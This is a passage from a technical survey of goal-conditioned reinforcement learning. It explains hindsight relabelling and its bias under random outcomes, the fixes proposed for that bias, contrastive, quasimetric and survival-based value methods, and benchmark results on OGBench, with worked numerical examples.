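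### Why a sparse reward can beat a detailed one

Andrychowicz and colleagues tried giving the agent more information through rewards based on the distance to the target, which is available at every step. Some versions penalised the agent for being far from the target, and others rewarded the progress made in one step. They also tried rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object. DDPG failed on every task with all of these rewards, with or without HER. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all, probably because clumsy early pushes usually moved it the wrong way and reduced its reward.

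However, Plappert and colleagues later tested a distance reward on a slightly different version of the same tasks. DDPG with HER learned from it, though it learned better from the sparse reward. Without HER, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from. So the failure of every shaped reward in 2017 was partly specific to that set-up.

Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage of sparse rewards. Distinguishing success from failure is easier for the value network than reproducing the complicated function of positions and rotations that a distance reward requires. A distance reward also favours going straight for the target, even when the hand should first get a proper grip on the object.

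Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) make the second point precise in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, a control theory paper. They compare the quadratic cost common in control engineering, which adds up squared distances to the target, with a reward that depends on the probability of being at the target. When nothing is random, they replace the probability with a bell-shaped function of the distance x, exp(−x²/2), which is 1 at the target and almost 0 a few units away.

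Suppose an agent starts 2 units from its target and has 20 steps. It can stay where it is, or it can back off to a distance of 4 for 10 steps to get around an obstacle, then stay on the target for the other 10.

| Plan | Total quadratic cost (x²/2 per step) | Total bell-shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| hover at distance 2 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 20 × 0.135 = 2.7 |
| back off, then arrive | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 0.0003 + 10 × 1 = 10.0 |

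The quadratic cost favours hovering because it heavily penalizes being far away. The bell-shaped reward gives almost no reward at nearly all distant positions, so the only penalty for a detour is the extra time.

Lawrence and Mesbah prove a general relation between the two objectives. Let pₜ be the probability density that the agent's next state at step t is the goal. Then for any policy

(1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ log pₜ ] ≤ log( (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ pₜ ] )

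This holds because the average of some logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of their average. When the randomness in the movement is Gaussian, log pₜ is a quadratic cost plus a constant, so the left side is the classical objective. A policy that does well on the classical objective is therefore guaranteed a minimum score on the goal objective. But a policy can do well on the goal objective and poorly on the classical one, as the detour shows. The two sides are equal only when pₜ stays constant, so the objectives match near the target but can differ greatly far from it.

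The theorem is about which policies score well, not how an agent finds them. Lawrence and Mesbah acknowledge that the goal reward gives no useful direction until the agent plans far enough ahead to "see" the goal. HER addresses that problem by relabelling episodes with goals that the agent did reach, but Lawrence and Mesbah don't use relabelling in their own experiments.

In one of those experiments, a policy had to swing up a double pendulum and balance it, with a perfect model of the physics. With the bell-shaped reward and a recent optimiser called SOAP, the policy held both links upright throughout the test. With the quadratic cost, it balanced them briefly at best. The bell-shaped reward failed with Adam, the default optimiser, so the choice of optimiser mattered too.

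The other experiment concerned a simulated chemical reactor with unknown reaction rates. This is a *dual control* problem, in which the agent's actions both steer the system and reveal how it works. The reward is the estimated probability of being at the target, so it stays low while the agent is unsure what state the reactor is in, and the agent can raise it by reducing that uncertainty. Agents with this reward spent more time near the target when their training covered the unknown rates. Agents with a quadratic cost gained little from the same training. The score was a bell-shaped function of the distance to the target, which favours agents trained on that kind of reward. The two case studies are small, but their results are consistent with those from the robot arm.

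### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

In the bit-flipping problem, an action always has the same result. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that HER introduces no bias into Q-learning in such deterministic environments, as long as every target can be reached from every start. The simulated arm tasks are also deterministic, which may explain why Plappert and colleagues saw no sign of bias in practice. Bias does appear in very random environments, as they suspected it would.

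Suppose an action ends the episode at once, leaving the agent at g 10% of the time and somewhere else otherwise. The agent takes it 100 times while aiming at g, and hindsight experience replay (HER) adds k = 4 relabelled copies of each attempt.

- In the 10 attempts that reach g, the original entry is a success with the label g. The four relabelled copies also get the label g, since g is where the agent ended up. That makes 50 successes.
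- In the 90 attempts that miss, the original entry is a failure with the label g. The four copies get the label of wherever the agent landed, so they add nothing to the data about g.

The data labelled g contain 50 successes in 140 entries, so the network learns a success rate of 0.36, although the true rate is 0.10. In general, an action with success rate p appears to succeed at the rate p(k + 1)/(1 + pk). With k = 8, the gamble's estimated success rate rises to 0.50.

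The error grows when the agent also gambles while pursuing other goals. Suppose it does so 900 times. About 90 of those attempts land on g, and relabelling turns them into 360 more successes for g. Relabelling never assigns g to the other 810, so the estimate becomes 410/500, or 0.82.

These errors change what the agent does. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, a safe route of 12 steps is worth 0.9¹¹ = 0.31. The agent wrongly values the gamble at 0.36, so it chooses a 10% chance of success over a certain one.

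In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) describe a survivorship bias in hindsight experience replay (HER). They trained a simulated car to drive through a traffic light, and with HER it learned to run the red light. Blier and Ollivier show that the same bias can determine the entire policy. They add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER learns to take this action every time because, once the final state is relabeled as the goal, the action always appears to have reached it.

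### Correcting the bias

In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) proposed an early fix for the bias, which they attributed to the agent's choices. Given the substituted goal, the policy might not have chosen the recorded action, so the relabelled data overstate how likely that action was. Lanka and Wu therefore made relabelled rewards larger than real ones to pull the policy towards the relabelled actions, and reported faster learning on two simulated tasks. But Blier and Ollivier proved that this mismatch causes no bias in Q-learning when outcomes are certain. For a gamble, the fix makes the bias worse. Doubling the relabelled rewards in the first example would raise the estimate from 0.36 to 0.64.

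The more direct approach is importance sampling, which gives a smaller weight to entries that are too common. Plappert and colleagues suggested it but expected the weights to make learning too erratic. According to Schramm and colleagues, a later attempt called Bias-Corrected HER wrongly assumes that the chance of each next state doesn't depend on the goal in the label. The chance does depend on that goal, because HER picks the label by looking at what happened next.

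Schramm and colleagues derive weights that take this into account. Relabelled entries for the gamble contain no failures at all, so no weighting of them alone could recover the true rate. They therefore mix in entries whose goals they draw at random, regardless of the outcome. If α is the share of such entries, the weight is

W = P(g | s, a) / [ α · P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · P(g | s′) ]

where P(g | s, a) is the chance that relabelling would pick g after action a in state s, and P(g | s′) is the same chance once the next state s′ is known. For the gamble, P(g | s, a) is 0.1, and P(g | s′) is 1 if the agent landed on g and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.5, successes get a weight of 0.1/0.55 = 0.18 and failures get 0.1/0.05 = 2. Half of the entries succeed 10% of the time and the other half always succeed, so 55% of all entries are successes. Their weighted total is 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.10, and that of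 the failures is 0.45 × 2 = 0.90. The estimate is 0.10, as it should be.

In practice the agent has to estimate these probabilities with a network, and extreme weights make the updates noisy. Schramm and colleagues limit the weights to a narrow range, which reintroduces some bias. The method also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. It matched HER on the deterministic arm tasks and did better when outcomes were random. A simulated robot throwing a ball in unpredictable wind hit its target 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER. A real wheeled robot was tested with a short cut that was sometimes blocked. When it was blocked, the robot reached 6 of 10 goals, compared with 4 of 10 for HER, a difference too small to prove much. In simulation, the method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for HER.

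Blier and Ollivier's correction doesn't reuse HER's labels in this way. It treats the reward as infinitely concentrated at the goal, which lets them calculate its average effect exactly. Each update raises the value of the goal that the current state achieves, then bootstraps using a goal drawn independently of the outcome. This removes the bias but makes learning noisier than with HER. In experiments by Schramm and colleagues, the values could grow without limit before suddenly collapsing.

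When the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the value of a goal is proportional to the discounted probability of being there. Schroecker and Isbell train a network to estimate that probability from the states that followed each action. The network's estimate is too low for events far in the future, and bootstrapped estimates are too low when rewards are rare, so the method updates towards whichever is larger. When they added noise to the sliding task that grew with the force of the arm's movements, HER learned quickly at first but settled on a noticeably worse policy than their method did.

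### Imitating relabelled episodes

Relabelling also allows an agent to learn without value estimates. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) treats any episode as a successful demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended. Its method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), collects episodes, labels each action with a state that the agent reached later, and trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. It then repeats these steps with the improved policy. Because GCSL does not bootstrap, it avoids the runaway value estimates described earlier. Ghosh and colleagues reported better results than standard reinforcement learning methods on several benchmark tasks, and proved that the procedure maximises a lower bound on the usual objective.

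The weakness of imitation is that it copies the agent's mistakes too. In the four-bit episode, the agent's first action on the way to 1010 was to flip bit 2, which was useless. Q-learning can work this out, but a policy trained to imitate that step learns to flip bit 2. Giving the policy the number of remaining steps as an input helps, because the detour is then an example only of how to reach 1010 in four steps.

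Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Imitating Past Successes Can Be Very Suboptimal*, where they show that a round of relabelling and imitation doesn't always improve the policy. Suppose there are two goals, g and h, and two actions, left and right. Going left leads to g 90% of the time and to h otherwise, and going right does the reverse. An agent that goes left for g and right for h is already optimal and succeeds 90% of the time.

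Now the agent practises each goal 100 times and imitates the relabelled data. It reached g 90 times by going left, and 10 times by going right while aiming at h. The imitating policy for g therefore goes left only 90% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Further rounds also give 0.82, so the agent never recovers.

Relabelling does damage because it mixes actions that the agent took for different goals, so the policy for g inherits some of the behaviour meant for h. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a modified version that guarantees improvement under some assumptions. It corrects for how common each action was in the pooled data. Left makes up 50% of all actions and 90% of those that led to g, a ratio of 1.8, while the ratio for right is 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of the policy that goes left 90% of the time by these ratios and rescaling them gives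 a policy that goes left about 99% of the time.

### Relabelling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats relabelling as a standard component and adjusts it to the problem. *PPAAS* (2025), on choosing component sizes for analog circuits, describes HER as a prominent approach to goal-conditioned learning but cautions against using it by default. If the reward already gives detailed feedback at every step, adding HER can make the agent need more data and may slightly worsen the result.

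When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, its designers can relabel a transition with a goal from any episode in the dataset, which resembles the "random" strategy that did worst in 2017. Many of those goals can't be reached from the transition's state. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise pairs that look reachable and samples those more often. Some methods still imitate relabelled data. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies two faults in GCSL, one of these methods. An agent that learns only from itself can entrench its early habits, and relabelling hides the agent's mistakes by turning every episode into a success. The paper's method adds a term that also trains the policy on failures. Contrastive methods learn to distinguish states that followed an action from states that didn't. They take their positive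 examples from later in the same episode, as the "future" strategy does.

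## How do current methods learn which states can be reached?

Hindsight experience replay learns from a yes-or-no signal, so its designers have to decide how close to the target counts as success. The tolerance can't be zero, because an arm moving through continuous space almost never lands on exactly the right coordinates. Several newer methods estimate how likely the agent is to end up at each state, or how long it would take to get there. Every recorded step gives some evidence about these quantities, whether or not the agent succeeded.

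### The chance of reaching a goal as its value

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After each step, a clock stops with probability 1 − γ. The state in which the clock catches the agent is random, and its distribution is the *discounted future-state distribution*:

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₁ = g) + γ · P(s₂ = g) + γ² · P(s₃ = g) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state after one step, s₂ the state after two, and so on. If the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ for each step it spends at g, in an episode that never ends, its expected reward at any step is 1 − γ times the chance of being at g. The discounted total of these expected rewards is the same formula, so the action value Q(s, a, g) is a probability. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on this identity, which Schroecker and Isbell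 had derived two years earlier.

In the corridor example, the target is 5 steps away and γ = 0.9. If the agent walks to the target and stays, it will be there when the clock stops as long as the clock runs past the first four steps, which has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Suppose the agent could also leap to the target in one step, but would then fall past it and never get up. It would be at the target when the clock stops only if that happens right after the first step, so the leap is worth 0.1.

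In a continuous space, the probability of reaching an exact state is zero, so these methods use a probability density instead. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every density at the goal g by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same and nobody has to decide how many degrees of rotation are as bad as a centimetre of distance. But if nothing is random, the true density is infinite at the states the agent reaches and zero everywhere else. A network can only approximate this with a smooth function, so its smoothness determines how much credit a near miss gets.

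### Contrastive RL: telling real futures from random ones

Estimating a density directly works well when the goal is a few coordinates, according to Eysenbach and colleagues, but it struggles when goals have many dimensions. Contrastive RL replaces the density estimate with a classifier, which it trains as follows:

1. Draw a state s and action a from the replay buffer.
2. For the positive example, take a state from later in the same episode. The gap between them is random, with the same distribution as the clock above.
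3. For the negative example, take a future state drawn in the same way from a random other point in the buffer.
4. Adjust a score f(s, a, x) so that σ(f) is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones, where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns a score into a probability.

The score is the dot product φ(s, a) · ψ(x), which uses the two-stream architecture of Schaul and colleagues with the action added to the first stream.

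To see what the classifier learns, fix s, a and a possible future x. Let p = p(x | s, a) be how often x occurs as a positive example for this pair, and q = p(x) how often it occurs as a negative one. Writing u for σ(f), training maximises

p · log u + q · log(1 − u)

The derivative with respect to u is zero when p/u = q/(1 − u), that is, when u/(1 − u) = p/q. Since u/(1 − u) equals e^f, the best score is

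f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] = log Q(s, a, g) − log p(g)

The last term doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest score is also the one most likely to lead to g. A policy network then learns to choose high-scoring actions for states and goals drawn at random from the buffer. The method uses no reward signal, tolerance or bootstrapping.

The two-goal example from the previous section shows how this method differs from imitation. Going left led to g 90% of the time, going right led there 10% of the time, and g made up half of all outcomes. The scores for g are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for left and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for right, so the policy always goes left, whereas the imitating policy did so only 90% of the time. The method also avoids the bias that random outcomes cause in hindsight experience replay. If an action reaches g in 10 of 100 attempts, the states where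 the other 90 ended also serve as positive examples, so g correctly makes up 10% of the positives.

However, the score describes how the agent behaved in the recordings, which mix attempts at many goals. If half of the recorded trips through a doorway turned off towards some other target, the doorway's score as a way to g is only about half what it should be. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a round of training approximately improves the policy if it discards trajectories that would have been much more or less likely under the goal they reached than under the commanded one. With a filter of strictness ε, the expected return for any goal falls by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This bound is weak, since with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it allows a loss of 1.98, while a return that is also a probability can't exceed 1. The filter sometimes hurt performance, and their main experiments leave it out.

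Current methods can also overestimate an action's value when episodes can end in failure. If the recording stops when the agent falls, the only future state recorded after the leap in the corridor is the target, g. Every positive example for the leap is then g, so its estimated value rises from 0.1 to 1, well above the 0.656 of the safe walk. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) attributes this kind of overestimate to the probability missing after a failure.

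In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, contrastive RL was the only method to learn the hardest arm task, moving an object from one bin to another, from exact state information without demonstrations or reward shaping. The other methods included a strong actor-critic algorithm with hindsight relabelling. From camera images, contrastive RL succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, while the other methods made no progress. When the researchers attached the camera to the moving hand, so that a wall initially hid the puck, success at pushing fell from 75% to about 35%.

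Contrastive RL was also tested offline, on a simulated ant that had to learn to navigate mazes from a fixed dataset. In the two largest mazes it reached 48.6% and 54.1% success, compared with 39.6% and 47.5% for IQL, a strong method that bootstraps its values, and 32.4% and 36.9% for imitation of relabelled data. IQL did better in the simplest maze, 87.5% to 81.9%. IQL didn't relabel goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding bootstrapping.

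### Quasimetric RL: distances and one-way doors

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, set out to learn the temporal distance d(s, g), the number of steps the *best* policy needs, even from recordings of an agent that behaved badly. They use a property that every such distance has. Travelling from s to g by way of w is one way to make the trip, so the shortest trip can't be longer:

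d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This is the *triangle inequality*. Ordinary distances also satisfy it and are the same in both directions, but temporal distances can be asymmetric. For example, falling off a table takes less time than climbing back on. A *quasimetric* is a function that satisfies the triangle inequality and gives every state a distance of zero to itself, but may be asymmetric.

Wang and colleagues prove that the quasimetrics on a set of states are exactly the functions that can be optimal costs of travelling between those states. With a single fixed goal, any function of the state can be the optimal value function of some problem. Learning about every goal at once therefore requires estimating more values, but only quasimetrics need to be considered.

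Their method, quasimetric RL, uses a network designed so that its output is always a quasimetric. If each step costs 1, training solves this problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, and the distance between them is then the length of that chain.

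For example, take three rooms. A one-way door leads from A to B, and ordinary doors join B to C and C to A. The recordings contain every possible step, so training limits five of the six distances to 1. Only B to A has no recorded step. The triangle inequality limits it to d(B, C) + d(C, A) = 2, and the maximisation pushes every distance up to its limit:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
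| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These are the correct distances. A symmetric network would have to set d(B, A) equal to d(A, B), which is at most 1, so it would send an agent in B back to a door that doesn't open from that side. Without the triangle inequality, nothing would stop d(B, A) from growing forever. Without the maximisation, setting every distance to zero would satisfy all the limits.

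The correct value for B to A can also be learned without a recording of that trip. One episode may contain the step from B to C and another the step from C to A, and the triangle inequality combines these steps. This is a simple case of *stitching*. Contrastive RL has no equivalent mechanism because its positive examples always come from a single episode.

The method assumes that outcomes are not random. Suppose an action reaches g 10% of the time and otherwise ruins the attempt. One lucky recording contains a step from s to g, so it limits d(s, g) to 1, and the method treats the gamble as a reliable one-step route. The implementation applies the limits on average over the recorded steps, which may reduce the error, but the objective does not count the failures. The theory also requires recordings that cover the relevant states and steps. If no episode went through a door, the learned distances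 will not reflect routes through it. Wang and colleagues prove that their objective recovers the optimal values exactly under ideal conditions, and approximately when a sufficiently flexible network has to meet slightly relaxed limits.

Wang and colleagues first tested quasimetric RL on a small problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. A planner with perfect knowledge of the physics scored 100. Averaged over nine target states, quasimetric RL scored 85.6, contrastive RL 53.8 and Q-learning with hindsight relabelling 22.1. Quasimetric RL's objective with a symmetric distance scored 73.3. Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored 85.5, so the network alone was enough on this problem, but not on the harder robot arm tasks, where DDPG with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods. Wang and colleagues explain that an actor-critic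 algorithm has to represent the values of its imperfect intermediate policies, and those values needn't obey the triangle inequality.

In the reported arm experiments, quasimetric RL was 4.9 times as sample-efficient as contrastive RL at pushing and 2.7 times at sliding. In offline mazes, where 100 is roughly the score of a handwritten controller, it averaged 162.9 for random goals, compared with 150.7 for contrastive RL. The gap was much larger, 142.3 to 62.3, for a single fixed goal that the recorded agents hadn't been heading for. The difference between how an agent behaved and how well it could have behaved should matter most in that case. The method also worked from camera images, although an image hides part of the state and so makes the outcome of an action look random.

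### Survival value learning: modelling the time of arrival

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The event of interest here is arrival at the goal. Let T be the number of steps the agent takes without success before the step that succeeds, so T = 0 if the next state meets the goal. With a reward of −1 for every unsuccessful step and an episode that ends on arrival, the agent pays the penalty at step t exactly when T > t. Taking expectations gives

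V(s, g) = −[ P(T > 0) + γ · P(T > 1) + γ² · P(T > 2) + … ]

For the walk down the corridor, T is always 4, so the first four probabilities are 1 and the rest are 0. The value is −3.44, as before.

The network estimates the *hazard* h_t, which is the chance of arriving at step t given that the agent hasn't arrived earlier. The chance that the agent still hasn't arrived after step t is P(T > t) = (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)…(1 − h_t), where T is the arrival step. Suppose the agent tries to get through a sticky door ten times. Four attempts succeed at the first step, three more succeed at the second, and the recordings of the other three then stop. The hazards that make these data most probable are h₀ = 4/10 and h₁ = 3/6, so P(T > 0) is 0.6 and P(T > 1) is 0.3. The three unfinished attempts are still informative because the agent needed more than two steps in each. Discarding them would raise the estimate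 of h₀ to 4/7. Statisticians call such data *right-censored*, and survival analysis was developed largely to use them.

This approach avoids bootstrapping and also captures more than an average distance. Suppose one route always takes 5 steps, while another is equally likely to take 1 step or 11. The second route takes 6 steps on average, but its value is (0 − 6.51)/2 = −3.26, which is better than the first route's −3.44. As Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues point out, discounting implies an attitude to risk, and a method that knows only the average number of steps would choose the first route.

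Estimating the hazards relies on the assumption that when an episode is cut off doesn't depend on how the attempt was going. A fixed limit of 1,000 steps satisfies this assumption, but a crash doesn't, and handling episodes that end in failure is left to future work. Random outcomes are not a problem in principle, as long as failed attempts at g stay in the training data with the label g. If training added g as a label only to episodes that reached it, the bias of hindsight experience replay would return. Like contrastive scores, the hazards describe the policy that produced the recordings.

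These methods also need a hand-set tolerance again, because they define arrival as coming within ε of the goal. *ChronoSRL* (2026), a later method in this family, adds an output that estimates how close the agent stays to the goal over time. Its training targets average over three nested regions around the goal, so it needs three hand-set tolerances instead of one.

The *SVL* project page reports results on offline tasks for a hierarchical version of the method, in which one policy picks intermediate targets and another pursues them. In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL, the best other hierarchical method, and 0–3% for methods without a hierarchy. In a giant maze with an ant and camera images as input, SVL succeeded 61% of the time, contrastive RL 47% and HIQL 6%. The comparisons with HIQL are more informative because both methods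 have a hierarchy, while contrastive RL has none and still came fairly close on the second task.

A survival value ignores whether the agent stays at the goal. In the corridor example, the leap arrives at once, so its value is 0 and it beats the walk at −3.44. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, saw this problem when they used the method for agents that collect their own data. A humanoid lunged at its target and fell over on arrival, and a robot arm overshot. They fix this by counting an arrival only after k consecutive steps at the goal. The leap then never counts as arriving, so its value drops to −1/(1 − γ) = −10, while the walk keeps its −3.44 because the agent stays where it stopped. They report that the corrected method spent 2 to 8 times as many steps at the goal as contrastive RL on long walking tasks, with very deep networks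 for both, and about as many on manipulation tasks. The four-legged ant did well in a maze even without the fix, probably because it rarely falls over.

### Three kinds of goal-reaching, and a link to skill learning

The leap and the walk are each sensible under a different definition of reaching the goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such definitions in the literature. With a *persistent goal*, the agent earns reward for every step it spends at g, as in contrastive RL. With *exact timing*, it has to be at g after exactly K steps. With an *opportunity window*, it has to arrive at some point within K steps, and what happens afterwards doesn't matter. Quasimetric RL and the original survival values are close to an opportunity window with no deadline.

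They prove that the best policies for the three versions can differ in the same environment. In their example, an agent can jump across a river, with an 8% chance of success, or walk over a bridge, which takes longer. The agent should jump if the window closes before it could cross the bridge, but should usually take the bridge if the window is long enough. An algorithm designed for one version may therefore do badly when evaluated on another.

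Still, all three versions reward an agent for making its future depend on the commanded goal. Suppose each of N states is equally likely to be the goal, and the agent has to be at the goal after exactly K steps. If the agent ignores its goal input, its probability of being at any given state after K steps is the same whatever the command. These probabilities add up to 1 over all N states, so its average success rate is exactly 1/N, regardless of its policy. An agent with perfect control has a success rate of 1. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, in each version, maximising performance is equivalent to maximising *goal sensitivity*, their measure of how strongly the commanded goal changes the agent's future.

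This connects goal-reaching to *unsupervised skill learning*, in which an agent practises without a task. The agent receives an arbitrary label z and learns to behave so that an observer could infer the label. Training maximises the mutual information between the label and the behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If eight equally likely labels lead to eight different rooms, the mutual information is 3 bits, and if they all lead to the same room, it is 0. A user can later match labels to goals, for instance by choosing label 5 to send a robot to the kitchen. Researchers had found that such skills help with goal-reaching, but it was unclear why skills that are easy to tell apart would be useful.

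Modirshanechi and colleagues prove bounds showing that goal sensitivity limits how distinguishable skills can be, so an agent can have highly diverse skills only if those skills also let it respond strongly to goals. The right measure of diversity depends on the kind of goal. Skill-learning methods may compare the states that skills reach after K steps, the states at a random time, or whole trajectories, and the theory matches a measure to each of the three kinds of goal. Pretraining with the wrong measure may produce diverse skills that don't help much. The proofs assume a finite set of states, each of which can be a goal, so they apply only by analogy to a robot with a camera.

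### Exploring with a single hard goal

These methods estimate reachability from recordings, so they seem to need recordings that come close to the goal. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tested contrastive RL without providing any such recordings. They used three simulated arm tasks (putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg into a hole) and a spiral maze. They gave the agent the same difficult target state in every training episode, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on. A random policy never succeeded on any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes, or in the maze in 400,000.

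The agents reached their first success after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Long before that, they had learned to move the hand to different places, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. They also did things that had little to do with the goal, such as flipping the lid over by punching it. Once they succeeded reliably, they visited fewer new positions. Agents in different runs found different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and dropped it gently.

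Giving the agent only the single hard goal worked considerably better than giving it a hand-designed mixture of easy, medium and hard goals. This is surprising, because until the agent gets near the goal it has no evidence about how to reach it, and its scores for that goal are guesses. Other algorithms did not benefit from being given only the hard goal. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, rarely reached the goals even with a detailed reward or hindsight relabelling. A method that proposes its own intermediate goals made progress only in the maze.

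Liu and colleagues tested whether the method works because the agent specialises in one target. Performance got worse when they also trained the policy network on the hard goal alone, instead of on many goals from the buffer, which is evidence against that explanation. The method became ineffective when they replaced the dot product of two embeddings with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together, so the structure of the score seems to matter. One possibility, which they don't claim, is that the embedding places an unvisited goal close to visited states that resemble it, so that aiming for the goal draws the agent towards the edge of the region it has explored. They say they have no theory of why the method works.

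When commanded to go to a position in a maze that it could not reach, the agent appeared to head for it, got stuck on the way and left a good part of the maze unexplored.

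## Why are distant goals hard, and how far do today's agents get?

Pushing a box across a table with a simulated arm takes about 50 steps. Steering a simulated humanoid through the largest maze in current benchmarks can take 3,000, and most of the methods described so far almost never succeed. A distant goal makes value estimates worse in two ways and makes the policy harder to learn.

### Errors that accumulate and differences that vanish

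Bootstrapping copies any error in the next state's estimate into the current state's estimate, then adds a new error. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) call this bias accumulation in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*.

For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the goal is 512 steps away. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a goal d steps away as γ^d, which is one factor of γ lower than in the corridor example. This goal is therefore worth 0.0058. If every update adds an error of 0.0001 to its estimate, the total overestimate is 0.0001 at one step from the goal, 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.0001 at two steps, and 0.0099 at 512 steps. The estimate is then nearly three times the true value. The same error on every action wouldn't change what the agent does, but real errors differ between actions.

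In their horizon-reduction study, Park and colleagues tested this on a "combination lock", a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which bootstraps after every step, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it bootstraps. As they lengthened the row from 256 to 4,096 states, the ordinary version's performance fell faster. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Bigger networks and smaller learning rates helped little or not at all.

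The second problem is that the value of a distant goal hardly depends on what the agent does next. Compare a step towards the goal with a wasted step that leaves the agent where it was, again with γ = 0.99:

| Distance to the goal | Value after a step towards it | Value after a wasted step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9606 | 0.9510 | 0.0096 |
| 500 | 0.00664 | 0.00657 | 0.000066 |

The difference in value between the two actions is about 145 times smaller at distance 500 than at distance 5. If the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, the agent picks the better action almost every time at distance 5, but only 52% of the time at distance 500, barely better than chance.

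Changing the discount helps only a little. At 500 steps the best discount is about 0.998, which raises the difference to 0.00074, still below the noise. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of −1 per step multiplies every difference by 100, but it multiplies the range of values by 100 too. Quasimetric RL estimates the number of steps directly, which makes the difference exactly 1 at any distance, but the network then has to distinguish 499 from 500.

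The *ratio* of the two values is the same at every distance, about 1.01. This favours methods that estimate the logarithm of the value, as contrastive RL does. It may also explain why a training loss designed for probabilities worked better than squared error in the horizon-reduction study. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to that loss's sensitivity to small differences between low values.

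Even with perfect values, a policy for distant goals would be hard to learn. The right first step depends on the layout between the agent and the goal, so moving the goal from one side of a wall to the other can reverse the direction of that step.

### OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is now a standard benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, with eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets of recorded behaviour. In the mazes, the agent controls a point, a four-legged ant with 8 joints or a humanoid with 21. Other tasks involve dribbling a ball, drawing pictures with simulated powders, or using a robot arm to arrange up to four cubes, operate a drawer and a window with locks, or solve a "Lights Out" puzzle, where pressing a button also toggles its neighbours.

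The goal is a complete state, or a camera image in some versions, but the success test may check only part of it, such as the agent's position in the mazes. The standard maze recordings, called "navigate", show an agent travelling between random places, and the standard arm recordings, called "play", show a scripted arm handling objects at random.

Each task has five fixed start-goal pairs, with small random variations, and the score is the average success rate. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent can stay there. Using several goals changes the conclusions. In an older single-goal test on the large ant maze, GCIQL, a goal-conditioned version of IQL, scored 64% and quasimetric RL scored 37%. On the same maze with five goals and new recordings, GCIQL scored 34% and quasimetric RL scored 75%.

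An average score can mislead. In Park and colleagues' *Transitive RL*, GCIQL scored 20% on a 20-button puzzle because it solved the first of five goals every time and never solved the other four.

The benchmark compares six methods: imitation of relabelled data, GCIVL (a variant of GCIQL that learns the values of states only), GCIQL, quasimetric RL, contrastive RL, and HIQL, which uses subgoals. These are success rates in per cent on the standard recordings:

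| Task | Imitation | GCIVL | GCIQL | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8 | 24 | 27 | 21 | 60 | 89 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 | 49 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
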